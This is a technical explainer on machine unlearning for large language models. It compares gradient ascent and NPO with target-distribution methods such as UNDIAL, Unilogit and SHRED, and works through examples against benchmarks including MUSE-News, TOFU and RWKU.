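# Pseudo-target distributions for forgetting in large language models and their sensitivity to design choices

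## What it means to give a model a target for forgetting

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain content. For large language models, the need comes mainly from privacy and copyright law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and publishers such as the New York Times have sued over articles in training corpora. A developer could comply by training a new model without the disputed text, but doing this for every request would be too expensive for a large model. Researchers therefore look for ways to adjust the existing model.

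One family of methods trains the model to reproduce a chosen set of next-word probabilities at each point in the unwanted text, with the unwanted continuation made unlikely. Each set is called a pseudo-target distribution, or target for short. It is "pseudo" because it stands in for the probabilities of a model that was not trained on the text, which is unavailable. The best-known alternatives, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, use no target and instead increase the model's error on the unwanted text. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) classifies target methods as "distribution-based" objectives. It says they offer finer control because a distribution sets a probability for every word in the vocabulary, while a training text specifies only one word at each point.

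### Probabilities, logits and the training loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Take the text "Harry Potter's two best friends are ___" and a model that has trained on the books:

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 5.19 | 180 | 0.90 |
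| Hermione | 2.77 | 16 | 0.08 |
| a | 1.10 | 3 | 0.015 |
| the | 0.00 | 1 | 0.005 |

The numbers are illustrative. No model produced them, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, each with some sliver of probability.

A logit is the raw score that the model computes for a token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Here the sum is 200, and Ron's probability is 180/200. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Changing a single logit changes all four probabilities, because they must add up to one.

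In ordinary training, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the text continues with "Ron", the loss is −ln 0.90, about 0.11, and if it continues with "the", the loss is 5.30. In a text that the model is supposed to forget, the actual next token is the forgotten token, which is "Ron" in this example.

### Matching a whole distribution

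Training toward a target needs a loss that compares two full probability distributions, such as cross-entropy. For a target q and a model's output p, cross-entropy is H(q, p) = −Σᵢ qᵢ ln pᵢ. If q puts all its probability on one token, this reduces to the ordinary training loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence subtracts the target's entropy H(q), which measures how spread out the target is, giving KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) = H(q, p) − H(q). It is zero only when the two distributions agree. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *UNDIAL* that when the target stays fixed, H(q) is constant, so minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the KL divergence.

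The order of the two distributions in a KL divergence affects which mistakes it penalises most, though either order gives zero when the model matches the target. Suppose a model not trained on the books would continue the sentence with "a" at 0.60, "the" at 0.30, and "Ron" and "Hermione" at 0.05 each (these numbers are also invented). With those probabilities as the target and the table's as the model, forward KL, KL(target‖model), is 3.27. Almost all of it comes from "a" and "the", to which the model gives far too little probability. Reverse KL, KL(model‖target), is 2.56, almost all of it from "Ron", to which the model gives far too much.

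Distillation trains one model, the student, on the probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the model is its own teacher. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to earlier work on regularising models and on teaching them new tasks without losing old ones. For unlearning, the practitioner also edits the teacher's output before training the student on it. Where the edit changes nothing, a student that starts as a copy of the teacher already matches its target.

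### The ideal target and why nobody has it

The forget set is the collection of texts whose content the model should lose. Strictly defined, the retain set is all the rest of the training data. In practice, it is a much smaller sample of other text that practitioners use during unlearning to protect the knowledge the model should keep. The retrained model is the result of training again from the same starting point without the forget set.

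Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, turn these into a formal goal. They write p\* for the output distribution of the retrained model and define unlearning as a search for the distribution, among those a given method can reach, with the smallest divergence from p\*. Taken literally, this definition suggests distilling from the retrained model. Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, call that model's outputs the gold standard for distillation but note that the model does not exist outside experiments. A developer who had the retrained model could deploy it instead of unlearning.

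Cost is only one reason the retrained model is unavailable. Qiu and colleagues observe that outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data. According to *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), even the company may be unable to use the complete retain set because of storage, privacy or access constraints. It is also unclear which documents to leave out, since a model may have learned a single fact from many of them. In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) compare finding them all to looking for a needle in a haystack. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) narrows the comparison with the retrained model to the positions where the unwanted knowledge appears, because it found that unlearning changes predictions mostly there. This narrower goal is just as intractable, since the retrained model's predictions are missing at those positions too.

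So the practitioner has to construct a substitute, usually from the original model's output. Vasilev and colleagues argue that the original and retrained models should be close because the forget set is small and resembles the rest of the data. The original's logits for all tokens other than the forgotten one should then be a good guess at the retrained model's. This is plausible for most positions in most texts, but it looks weaker in the running example, where the 0.08 probability for Hermione also comes from the books.

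### The test beds

A substitute target is a guess about an unseen model, and researchers can check the guess, or at least its consequences, on a few public test beds. Most of these use ROUGE-L, which measures how much the model's text shares words, in the same order, with a reference text. Each also has separate scores for forgetting and retained ability. Because improving one score usually worsens the other, researchers run a method at many settings and plot the best combinations as a trade-off curve (a Pareto frontier).

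MUSE-News comes from Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*. It consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain. The base model, Llama 2 7B, predates the articles. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it once on both sets, to get the model that needs unlearning, and once on the retain set alone, to get the retrained model. There are four main scores, all in percent:

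- VerbMem gives the model the opening of a forget article and compares its continuation with the real one by ROUGE-L.
- KnowMem does the same for answers to questions about the articles.
- Utility is KnowMem on the retain set.
- PrivLeak measures whether an outsider could detect that the forget articles had been in the training data.

PrivLeak is based on an attack that looks for unusually low loss. AUC measures the attack's success. It is 0.5 when the attack cannot tell forget articles from unseen ones and near 0 or 1 when it separates them almost perfectly. PrivLeak is the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' AUCs, divided by the retrained model's AUC. The original model had an AUC of about 0 and the retrained model 0.47, so the original model's PrivLeak is (0 − 0.47)/0.47, or roughly −100%. Large negative values mean too little forgetting, while large positive values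 mean that the loss on the forget articles has become suspiciously high.

| MUSE-News | VerbMem | KnowMem | PrivLeak | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |

In the second row, a model that never trained on the articles still scores 33.1 on questions about them, because its guesses share words with the right answers. A method that brings KnowMem to zero has therefore overshot. In tests by Lee and colleagues, plain gradient ascent reduced both KnowMem and utility to zero.

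Researchers can also grade a target directly by comparing it with the retrained model. Vasilev and colleagues took 100 forget samples from MUSE-News and measured the KL divergence between the retrained model's outputs and two kinds of target. They built the first kind once, from the original model, by lowering the forgotten token's logit by a fixed amount. On average, these targets were no closer to the retrained model than the original model's unedited outputs were. The second kind, which they rebuilt from the changing model during training, ended up closer. This is one small sample from one benchmark, but it shows that a target can produce forgetting without being a good estimate of the retrained model's outputs.

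*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs on each, all written by GPT-4. The task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20). No earlier training data can mention these people, so the retrained model can be made with little compute, by fine-tuning the base model on the remaining authors only. Forgetting is measured with the truth ratio, which divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right one, each adjusted for length. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retrained model's. A value above 0.05 means that the test does not detect a difference. Scores from different tasks are not comparable, because the same gap gives a smaller p-value when there are more questions, and the 10%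 task has 400 while the 1% task has 40.

TOFU's model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores. These are answer probability, ROUGE-L and truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. A single very low score reduces the harmonic mean much more than the arithmetic mean. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an arithmetic mean of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

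TOFU's retrained model, the ideal that unlearning is meant to match, often gives false answers about the forgotten authors. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o judged 74% of these answers to be hallucinations. One author's father was a civil engineer and the mother was unemployed, but when the model was asked about the parents, its answer described them as a makeup artist and a research scientist. A faithful copy of the retrained model would therefore also give fluent but false answers. Someone who wants refusals or visible uncertainty needs a different target from the one in the formal definition.

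RWKU tests the forgetting of knowledge about 200 famous people that the models acquired in their original training. Jin and colleagues supply only the person's name and the model, with no forget or retain texts, and suggest using the model itself to generate the texts to unlearn from. They test forgetting with 13,131 probes (fill-in-the-blank sentences, questions, and adversarial prompts designed to elicit the answer) and score them by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer that the response recovers. Another 11,379 probes cover neighbouring facts. After forgetting Stephen King, the model should not be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Standard tests of general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency measure utility. RWKU has no retrained model, so the right forgetting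 score is unknown, and Vasilev and colleagues could only shade a region of their plot that they considered plausible.

The Training Data Extraction Challenge set holds 15,000 sequences of 200 tokens from the Pile, a public training corpus, that GPT-Neo models have memorised. Dong and colleagues compare their unlearned models with the original GPT-Neo but don't report results for a model retrained without these sequences. They measure forgetting with memorization accuracy, the share of positions at which the model's top choice is the true next token, and extraction likelihood, which measures how many short runs of tokens in the model's continuation also occur in the real one. They measure retained ability with question-answering tests and MAUVE, a score for the quality of open-ended text. Before unlearning, the smallest GPT-Neo scores 0.202 on extraction likelihood (with three-token runs)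 and 0.718 on MAUVE.

| Test bed | Content to forget | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE-News | BBC articles | Yes |
| TOFU | Invented authors | Yes |
| RWKU | Famous people | No |
| Extraction Challenge set | Memorised Pile sequences | No |

A retrained model exists only when the content was added after the original training, in a short fine-tuning run. The more realistic case is knowledge learned from many documents during the original training, for which there is no retrained model to compare against.

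Lee and colleagues use "target model" for the model before unlearning, while Hu and colleagues use "Target" for the retrained model. From here on, "target" always means a next-token distribution.

### The decisions in order

Someone who sets out to unlearn a text this way has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. Whether to use a target at all, or to raise the loss.
2. How far to lower the forgotten token: by a fixed amount γ (the shift size) taken off its logit, to the level of an even spread over the vocabulary, or to zero.
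3. Which other tokens receive the probability that this frees.
4. Whether to build the target from the model's own output, or from a second model or an altered text, as in the early *Who's Harry Potter* experiment.
5. At which positions to apply it, in which direction to measure the divergence, and whether the teacher stays frozen or changes with the student.
6. How strong to make the edit, and what learning rate, batch size and training length to use.
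7. How to compare the result with other methods and check that the content is gone, including by a relearning test, a brief fine-tuning on a little of the forgotten material to see how much returns.

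## Why a target behaves differently from a raised loss

Gradient ascent (GA) and training toward a target can both lower the probability of "Ron" from 0.90. They differ in how strongly they change the logits at each stage of training and in whether they ever stop changing them. A short calculation on the logits at a single position shows both differences and where negative preference optimization (NPO) fits between the two methods.

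### Gradient ascent

GA runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, so it minimises ln p_y, where y is the forgotten token. By the softmax formula, the derivative of ln p_y is 1 − p_y with respect to the forgotten token's logit and −p_j with respect to the logit of any other token j. If the logits could move freely, a training step would move each one against its derivative, lowering the logit of "Ron" by 0.10 and raising those of "Hermione" by 0.08, "a" by 0.015 and "the" by 0.005, all multiplied by the step size.

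The push is therefore weakest on the most strongly memorised text. It is 0.10 when "Ron" has probability 0.90, and 0.99 when "Ron" has probability 0.01. At 0.01 the model almost never produces the name, yet every further step still lowers the logit for "Ron" by nearly the full step size. The loss has no minimum, because ln p_y keeps falling as p_y approaches zero. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the same derivative. In its GA run, the loss on retained text exploded within tens of steps and model utility fell to zero.

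The same imbalance appears among the tokens of a single batch, where the largest pushes go to tokens to which the model already assigns low probability. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) attributes most of GA's excess forgetting to this weighting. It tracked GA's effect on other data step by step and found damage similar in size to the forgetting, or greater. It proposes multiplying each token's log-likelihood by the token's current probability, p. With the multiplier held constant in the derivative, the push becomes p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.90 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01.

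GA also raises the remaining tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the gap between "Hermione" and "a" widens with each step, and the model ends up almost certain of one alternative. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du et al., 2026) found this kind of certainty in models unlearned with GA and NPO. On questions about hazardous biology, the models' distributions for the first token of the answer had extremely low entropy, with very high logits on a few tokens. Many of those tokens were rare or irrelevant, whereas the calculation predicts that the original runner-up should become the most likely token. Some of the damage probably comes from updates at other positions, which change the same weights.

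### A fixed target

For a fixed target q, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to logit j is p_j − q_j, since the qᵢ add up to one. Each logit therefore moves in proportion to the gap between the target q_j and the model's probability p_j, as *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) also derives, and stops moving when p = q. Forward KL gives the same derivative, but reverse KL does not.

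Suppose the practitioner lowers the logit of "Ron" by 5.19, which makes it as likely as "the". The target is then "Hermione" 0.76, "a" 0.14, and "Ron" and "the" 0.05 each. The first step pushes "Ron" down by 0.85 and "Hermione" up by 0.68, with smaller rises for "a" (0.13) and "the" (0.04). The loss starts at 2.78 and cannot go below 0.78, the entropy of the target. If training overshoots and "Ron" drops to 0.01, the next step pushes it back up by 0.04.

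*CE-U* (2025) uses a more extreme target, which gives the forgotten token zero probability, and makes the same comparison with GA. The gradient from CE-U is large when the model is confident of the forgotten token and small when the model is already unsure.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, kept the direction of GA but made the push fade. For one forget example, their loss is (2/β) ln(1 + r^β), where r is the current likelihood of the text divided by its likelihood under the original model, and β is a positive constant that sets the strength of the damping. Differentiating gives GA's gradient multiplied by a weight:

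W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r = 1, so W = 1 and NPO is identical to GA. Suppose the probability of "Ron" then falls from 0.90 to 0.01, so that r = 0.011. With β = 0.1, the value Dong and colleagues used, r^β is 0.64 and W is 1.28/1.64, or about 0.78, so NPO still applies about 78% of GA's push even though the token is 90 times less likely. With β = 1, W would be 0.02. As β approaches zero, W approaches 1 everywhere and NPO reduces to GA.

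The table gives the push on the logit of "Ron" under all three losses.

| Probability of "Ron" | GA | NPO (β = 0.1) | Fixed target (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 down | 0.10 down | 0.85 down |
| 0.50 | 0.50 down | 0.49 down | 0.45 down |
| 0.05 | 0.95 down | 0.81 down | none |
| 0.01 | 0.99 down | 0.77 down | 0.04 up |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 down | 0.40 down | 0.05 up |

The NPO column shrinks in the lower rows but never reaches zero or changes sign. W is positive for every r above zero, so the push disappears only in the limit where the text's probability is zero. Contrary to what Gu and colleagues write, the loss has a lower bound of zero, but the model could reach it only with an infinitely low logit. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a two-class logistic model whose forget examples overlap little, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number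 of steps under GA and to its logarithm under NPO. The damping therefore makes the distance grow much more slowly, but still without limit.

How soon the damping takes effect depends on whether r is computed for each token or for the whole response. The table uses the per-token loss of Dong and colleagues, whereas Zhang and colleagues compute r for the whole response. If every token in a 20-token answer becomes half as likely, r for the whole answer is 2⁻²⁰ and W is 0.40. Computed per token, r is 0.5 and W is 0.97. Two implementations with the same β can therefore behave quite differently, and the whole-response version damps long texts more than short ones.

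The damping has little effect early on in either version. *Simplicity Prevails*, which proposes a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference, lists this among NPO's faults.

### The training curves

Dong and colleagues compared GA, NPO and their own method, UNDIAL, on MUSE-News. UNDIAL trains toward a fixed target made by lowering the forgotten token's logit. Throughout training, they measured the average KL divergence between each model and the benchmark's reference models, separately on the forget and retain sets. Under NPO, the divergence on the forget set stayed roughly constant at first, then the model began to unlearn and soon collapsed. Under GA, the model collapsed faster. UNDIAL reached a much lower divergence on the forget set in far fewer steps and stayed there.

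From the table, one would expect a plateau followed by a collapse, because the push on a memorised token grows as the token becomes less likely and nothing stops it. The practical difficulty is knowing when to stop training. When Zhang and colleagues used GA to forget 1% of TOFU's authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped drastically. They found no discernible pattern in the best stopping time across tasks.

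Their own NPO runs on TOFU look much better than the ones on MUSE-News, with forget quality reaching a plateau and staying there through ten epochs. Both results can hold because a method that drifts slowly enough can look stable for the length of a run. The learning rate in the TOFU runs also fell steadily after the first epoch, which would slow any drift, though GA had the same schedule and collapsed anyway. The lack of an endpoint is therefore a reason to distrust long NPO runs, but it doesn't prove that a short one will fail.

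The sizes in the table also need careful interpretation, because both groups trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of its recent gradients. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant therefore hardly changes the steps, and GA's initial push of 0.10 does not mean that it starts eight times more slowly than a target with a push of 0.85. If W shrinks on all examples together, AdamW may similarly undo part of the damping. It does preserve the direction of each push and the relative weight of different tokens within a batch. Near a target, the pushes change sign and largely cancel over successive steps, while under GA they keep adding up.

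### What an endpoint leaves open

A model can converge to a bad target. The target above gives "Hermione" a probability of 0.76, although the model learned that name from the same books. Training toward this target would converge smoothly and leave the model assigning "Hermione" a higher probability than before.

An endpoint at the forget positions also does not protect other text. The logits cannot move freely, because a training step changes weights that the model uses in every context, and p − q at a forget position contains no information about what happens elsewhere. Dong and colleagues ran UNDIAL with shifts of 2, 4, 8 and 16 at two learning rates, and every run converged. Shifts of 2, 4 and 8 ended at similar distances on the forget set, but larger shifts ended further from the reference model on the retain set. Convergence rules out endless drift, but the model may still have lost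 a good deal by the time it settles.

### Stopping points without a target

Loss-raising methods can also have endpoints. The simplest way to get one is to add ordinary training on the retain set, a combination known as GradDiff. According to *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, this holds the model where the effects of the two losses balance. That point depends on the relative weight of the losses and need not correspond to a sensible amount of forgetting.

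Yao (2026), in *H2DF*, sets the amount explicitly, as a range of acceptable loss for each forget example. Before training, the original model scores a calibration set of similar texts that are not in the forget set. For each forget example, the method takes two quantiles of the losses on calibration texts of comparable length, type and original loss. These become the lower and upper ends of a band, a and b. In the MUSE-News runs they were the median and the 90th percentile. If s is the example's current average loss per token, the push on s is

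σ((a − s)/τ) − w·σ((s − b)/τ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), τ sets how gradually the push changes near the edges, and w is the weight of the upper limit. A positive value raises the loss and a negative one lowers it. Yao illustrates the method with an invented answer that has a loss of 0.4 and a band from 1.4 to 2.2. Using the MUSE-News settings of τ = 0.25 and w = 0.5, the pushes are:

| Loss on the answer | Push on the loss |
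|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.98 up |
| 1.4 | 0.48 up |
| 1.8 | 0.08 up |
| 2.2 | 0.21 down |
| 3.0 | 0.48 down |

The two terms balance at a loss of about 1.9. In practice, many examples missed the band. After 50 steps on MUSE-News, 56% of the examples in a validation sample were above it, and 79.5% were above it when Yao left out the upper limit. With a different random seed, 93% were still below it after 50 steps. Shared weights may explain some of the overshoot, since raising the loss on one article tends to raise it on similar ones. Yao still had to choose among saved checkpoints, and warns that a poorly matched calibration set, however large, produces the wrong band.

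Even a correct loss band constrains only the average loss on each example. An average loss of 1.9 means that the forgotten tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.15. A target specifies how the remaining 0.85 is divided among the other tokens, which the average loss does not determine.

*BLADE* (2026) raises the entropy of the distribution at each forget position until it reaches a chosen fraction of the maximum, after which the gradient at that position is exactly zero. In the four-token example, the entropy starts at 0.39 and the maximum is 1.39, so with a fraction of 0.9 the entropy would stop being raised at 1.25.

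*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) describes a method, MASC, that compares the forgotten token with the k most likely other tokens. It computes a margin, which in its basic form is the forgotten token's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other tokens' logits. With k = 2 and "Ron" as the forgotten token, the other tokens are "Hermione" and "a", and the margin is ln 180 − ln(16 + 3), or 2.25. The practitioner chooses a limit ρ on the forgotten token's share of the total probability of these k + 1 tokens. For "Ron", this share starts at 180/199, or 0.90. A limit of 0.5 corresponds to a margin of zero, where "Ron" is as likely as the other two tokens combined.

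MASC lowers the forgotten token's logit with a constant push until the margin is below its limit by a small allowance. Meanwhile, it raises the rivals' logits in proportion to their probabilities, so "Hermione" gets 84% of the increase and "a" gets 16%. Both pushes then stop. "The" receives no direct push at any stage, though its logit can still change through the shared weights. A separate loss keeps the model close to the original on retain texts.

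MASC also uses the margin to decide when to end the whole run. It checks 8 to 16 forget examples as it trains and stops once the share of positions over the limit has dropped to a tolerance α. For a text of T tokens that meets this condition, the probability that the model reproduces it exactly is at most ρ raised to the power (1 − α)T, with the exponent rounded up to a whole number. For 100 tokens, with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, that is 0.5⁹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷. The bound covers only verbatim copying, and Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that it does not control whether the model can still give the same information in other words.

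They also tested their stopping rule with other losses. Under GradDiff and SimNPO, the variant from *Simplicity Prevails*, the share of positions over the limit stayed close to its initial value for the same amount of training, so the rule would not have stopped either run.

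## Lowering the forgotten token's logit: fixed shift, uniform level or complete removal

Training toward a target distribution has an endpoint, which depends first on the forgotten token's probability in the target. Researchers have set this probability in three ways. In UNDIAL, Dong and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from the token's logit. In Unilogit, Vasilev and colleagues lower the logit until the token's probability is one divided by the vocabulary size. In SHRED, Hu and colleagues remove the token completely.

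The table shows the resulting targets for the running example. The last two columns assume a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in which the unlisted tokens have a combined probability of almost zero.

| Next token | Original | Shift of 3 | Shift of 10 | Uniform level | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.0004 | 0.00003 | 0 |
| Hermione | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| a | 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
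| the | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Because only the logit of "Ron" changes, the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities stay the same. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) also notes this for UNDIAL. If the forgotten token's probability goes from p to q_y, every other token's probability grows by the factor (1 − q_y)/(1 − p), which is up to ten for "Hermione".

The last three columns differ only in the row for "Ron". With a cross-entropy loss, the initial gradient on its logit is p − q_y, which is 0.59 for a shift of 3 and 0.90 for the other three targets. The choice among those three therefore hardly affects training until the model has lowered the probability of "Ron" to a fraction of a percent.

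### A fixed shift

To build UNDIAL's target, the practitioner chooses a shift size γ and edits the original model's logits z:

q = softmax(z̃), where z̃_y = z_y − γ and z̃ᵢ = zᵢ for every other token i

The effect is simplest in terms of odds, the token's probability divided by the combined probability of all the others. Let S be the sum of exp(zᵢ) over every token except y. By the softmax formula, p = exp(z_y)/(exp(z_y) + S), so the original odds p/(1 − p) equal exp(z_y)/S. The shift leaves S unchanged and turns the numerator into exp(z_y − γ), which gives

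q_y/(1 − q_y) = e^(−γ) · p/(1 − p)

A shift of 3 thus divides the odds by about 20, and a shift of 10 divides them by about 22,000. "Ron" starts with odds of 0.90/0.10, or 9. A shift of 3 reduces the odds to 0.45, or a probability of 0.31.

The effect of the same division depends heavily on the token's starting probability. A shift of 3 lowers the odds of a token at 0.99 from 99 to 4.9, which is still a probability of 0.83, while a token at 0.30 falls to 0.02. A single value of γ can therefore nearly eliminate tokens the model was unsure of and leave the most firmly memorised ones still highly probable.

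Very high probabilities are common in this kind of experiment. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* examined 7,211 positions in TOFU's forget texts after fine-tuning LLaDA-8B on the benchmark. The forgotten token had a probability above 0.9 at 92.2% of them and above 0.99 at 77.2%. LLaDA fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, so the exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary language models. If they did, lowering the forgotten token's logit by 3 would still leave it with a target probability above 0.83 at more than three quarters of the positions.

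Dong and colleagues say the shift encourages the model to produce the second most likely token instead. This is true only if γ is larger than the gap between the top two logits. In the running example, the gap is ln(180/16), or 2.4. With γ = 2, one of the values they tried on MUSE-News, "Ron" would keep a probability of 0.55, so a model that matched this target perfectly would still answer "Ron" whenever it picked its most likely token.

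Measuring the forgotten tokens' probabilities therefore helps in choosing γ. To lower a token's probability from p to below one half, the shift must exceed ln[p/(1 − p)], which is 2.2 for p = 0.90, 4.6 for p = 0.99 and 6.9 for p = 0.999.

The Python function that Dong and colleagues published uses a shift of 10. It returns a separate loss for each position, so users have to average them before the backward pass. It also doesn't exclude padding, the filler tokens that bring the texts in a batch to equal length.

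### A uniform level

Vasilev and colleagues fix the result of the edit instead of its size. They require the forgotten token's probability in the target to be 1/|V|, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Let h be the logit that achieves this. With S as before,

exp(h)/(exp(h) + S) = 1/|V|

Multiplying out gives exp(h) · (|V| − 1) = S, and so

h = ln[S/(|V| − 1)]

The new logit, h, is the logarithm of the average of exp(zᵢ) over the other tokens. In the running example, S is 20 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the logit falls from 5.19 to ln(20/31,999), or about −7.4.

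Subtracting h from z_y gives the shift that UNDIAL would need for the same target. Since z_y − ln S is the logarithm of the original odds, the equivalent shift is

γ = ln[(|V| − 1) · p/(1 − p)]

The table compares this shift with the results of two fixed ones.

| Original probability | After a shift of 3 | After a shift of 10 | Shift needed to reach 1/32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 9.5 |
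| 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.0004 | 12.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.004 | 15.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 17.3 |

Unilogit adapts the shift to the model's confidence at each position, which a single γ can't do. The formula works equally well with the frozen original model and with the changing one that Vasilev and colleagues use.

In code, computing h from the other tokens' logits is safer than using the formula with 1 − p. The 16-bit number format common in training, bfloat16, rounds 0.999 to exactly 1, which would make the formula divide by zero.

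### Complete removal

In the simpler of SHRED's two variants, Hu and colleagues set the forgotten token's logit to −∞, which makes its probability zero. They keep the K most likely of the remaining tokens and rescale them to add up to one. If 𝒦 is the set of kept tokens, the target is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σ_{j∈𝒦} exp(zⱼ) for i in 𝒦, and qᵢ = 0 otherwise

With K = 2, the running example's target is 0.84 for "Hermione" and 0.16 for "a". Hu and colleagues apply this edit only at selected positions and leave the teacher's logits unchanged elsewhere.

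As printed, their loss restricts the student to the same K tokens and rescales its probabilities too before computing the divergence. At a forget position, those tokens exclude the forgotten one. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher gives "Hermione" 0.84 and "a" 0.16 after rescaling, exactly as in the target, so the loss and its gradient are both zero while "Ron" still has a probability of 0.90. The loss at the unedited positions also starts at zero, so training with the printed formula would change nothing. Since Hu and colleagues report substantial forgetting, their code presumably differs from the formula. One remedy is to compute the student's probabilities over the full vocabulary. The loss then starts at −ln(0.08 + 0.015), or 2.35, and the first step pushes the logit of "Ron" down by 0.90.

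Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, had already used complete removal in a method called PROD, with a loss over the whole vocabulary. They also tested whether zero is the best value for the forgotten token's entry in the target. A parameter α sets this entry to −α times the token's original probability, and the other entries add up to one regardless of α. For "Ron", the entry is 0 when α = 0, 0.09 when α = −0.1, and −0.09 when α = 0.1.

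A negative entry is not a probability, but the cross-entropy can still be computed with it. The term for "Ron" becomes 0.09 · ln p_y, which is the gradient ascent loss with a small weight, added to the ordinary training loss for the other tokens. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, positive values of α made the model collapse, and larger values made it collapse sooner. Small negative values produced some forgetting but did worse than α = 0.

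That is direct evidence that removing the token completely works better than leaving it a small probability, though it comes from code models and from a measure that favours removal. Jiang and colleagues score forgetting of copyrighted code by how little the model's output overlaps with the original file. They don't compare against a retrained model, so a method isn't penalised for making the original text too unlikely.

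Removal has two technical drawbacks. First, the model can't match the target exactly, because no finite logit gives a probability of zero. This matters little in practice with cross-entropy, because the gradient on the token's logit shrinks as the token becomes less likely. Second, removal rules out reverse KL over the full vocabulary, because the term p_y ln(p_y/q_y) is infinite when q_y is zero. Unilogit uses reverse KL and therefore needs q_y above zero. A large fixed shift can approximate removal with that loss, since γ = 30 leaves "Ron" with a probability of about 10⁻¹².

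### Whether the uniform level is a neutral choice

Vasilev and colleagues present the absence of γ as an advantage of Unilogit. There is indeed one number fewer to tune. But a practitioner could aim for any other level c in the same way, with a shift of

ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[c/(1 − c)]

For c = 0.01, the logit must drop by 6.8 when the original probability is 0.90 and by 9.2 when it is 0.99. Unilogit is the case c = 1/|V|, and removal is the limit as c goes to zero. Vasilev and colleagues have therefore fixed the hyperparameter at 1/|V|, and that choice needs its own justification.

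They give three reasons for using a uniform probability: it represents complete uncertainty, untrained models produce nearly uniform outputs, and it adds no bias, because nobody knows the token's true probability after retraining.

The first reason would apply if the target were uniform over the whole vocabulary, but in the running example the target gives "Hermione" 0.80 and "Ron" 0.00003, which almost rules out "Ron" as the next word. The second reason describes the wrong model, because the retrained model has learned from everything except the forget set. As for bias, the level depends on the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 has 128,256, so the same word in the same sentence gets about a quarter of the target probability with Llama 3.1 that it gets with Llama 2.

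The true level can be measured on TOFU. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) compared the average probabilities that the original and retrained versions of Llama 3.2 1B gave to the words carrying the answers in the forget set, excluding function words and words repeated from the question.

| Authors to forget | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.957 | 0.415 |
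| 5% | 0.953 | 0.384 |
| 1% | 0.953 | 0.399 |

A model that was never trained on these authors still gives the correct answer tokens an average probability of about 0.4, some 50,000 times the uniform level for its vocabulary. This is probably partly because names and professions span several tokens, and the model is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts the later ones. For example, one forgotten author's father was an optometrist. "Opt" is hard to guess, but any model that predicts English well can easily complete the word from there.

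By the odds formula, a shift of about 3.4 would lower a probability of 0.957 to 0.415, and the other two rows give almost the same shift. This suggests that the small values of γ in Dong and colleagues' experiments are closer to the retrained model, on average, than the shifts of 10 or more implied by a uniform level. But the average could be misleading if the retrained model gives some answer tokens a probability near 1 and others near 0, because no single shift or level would then be right for most of them.

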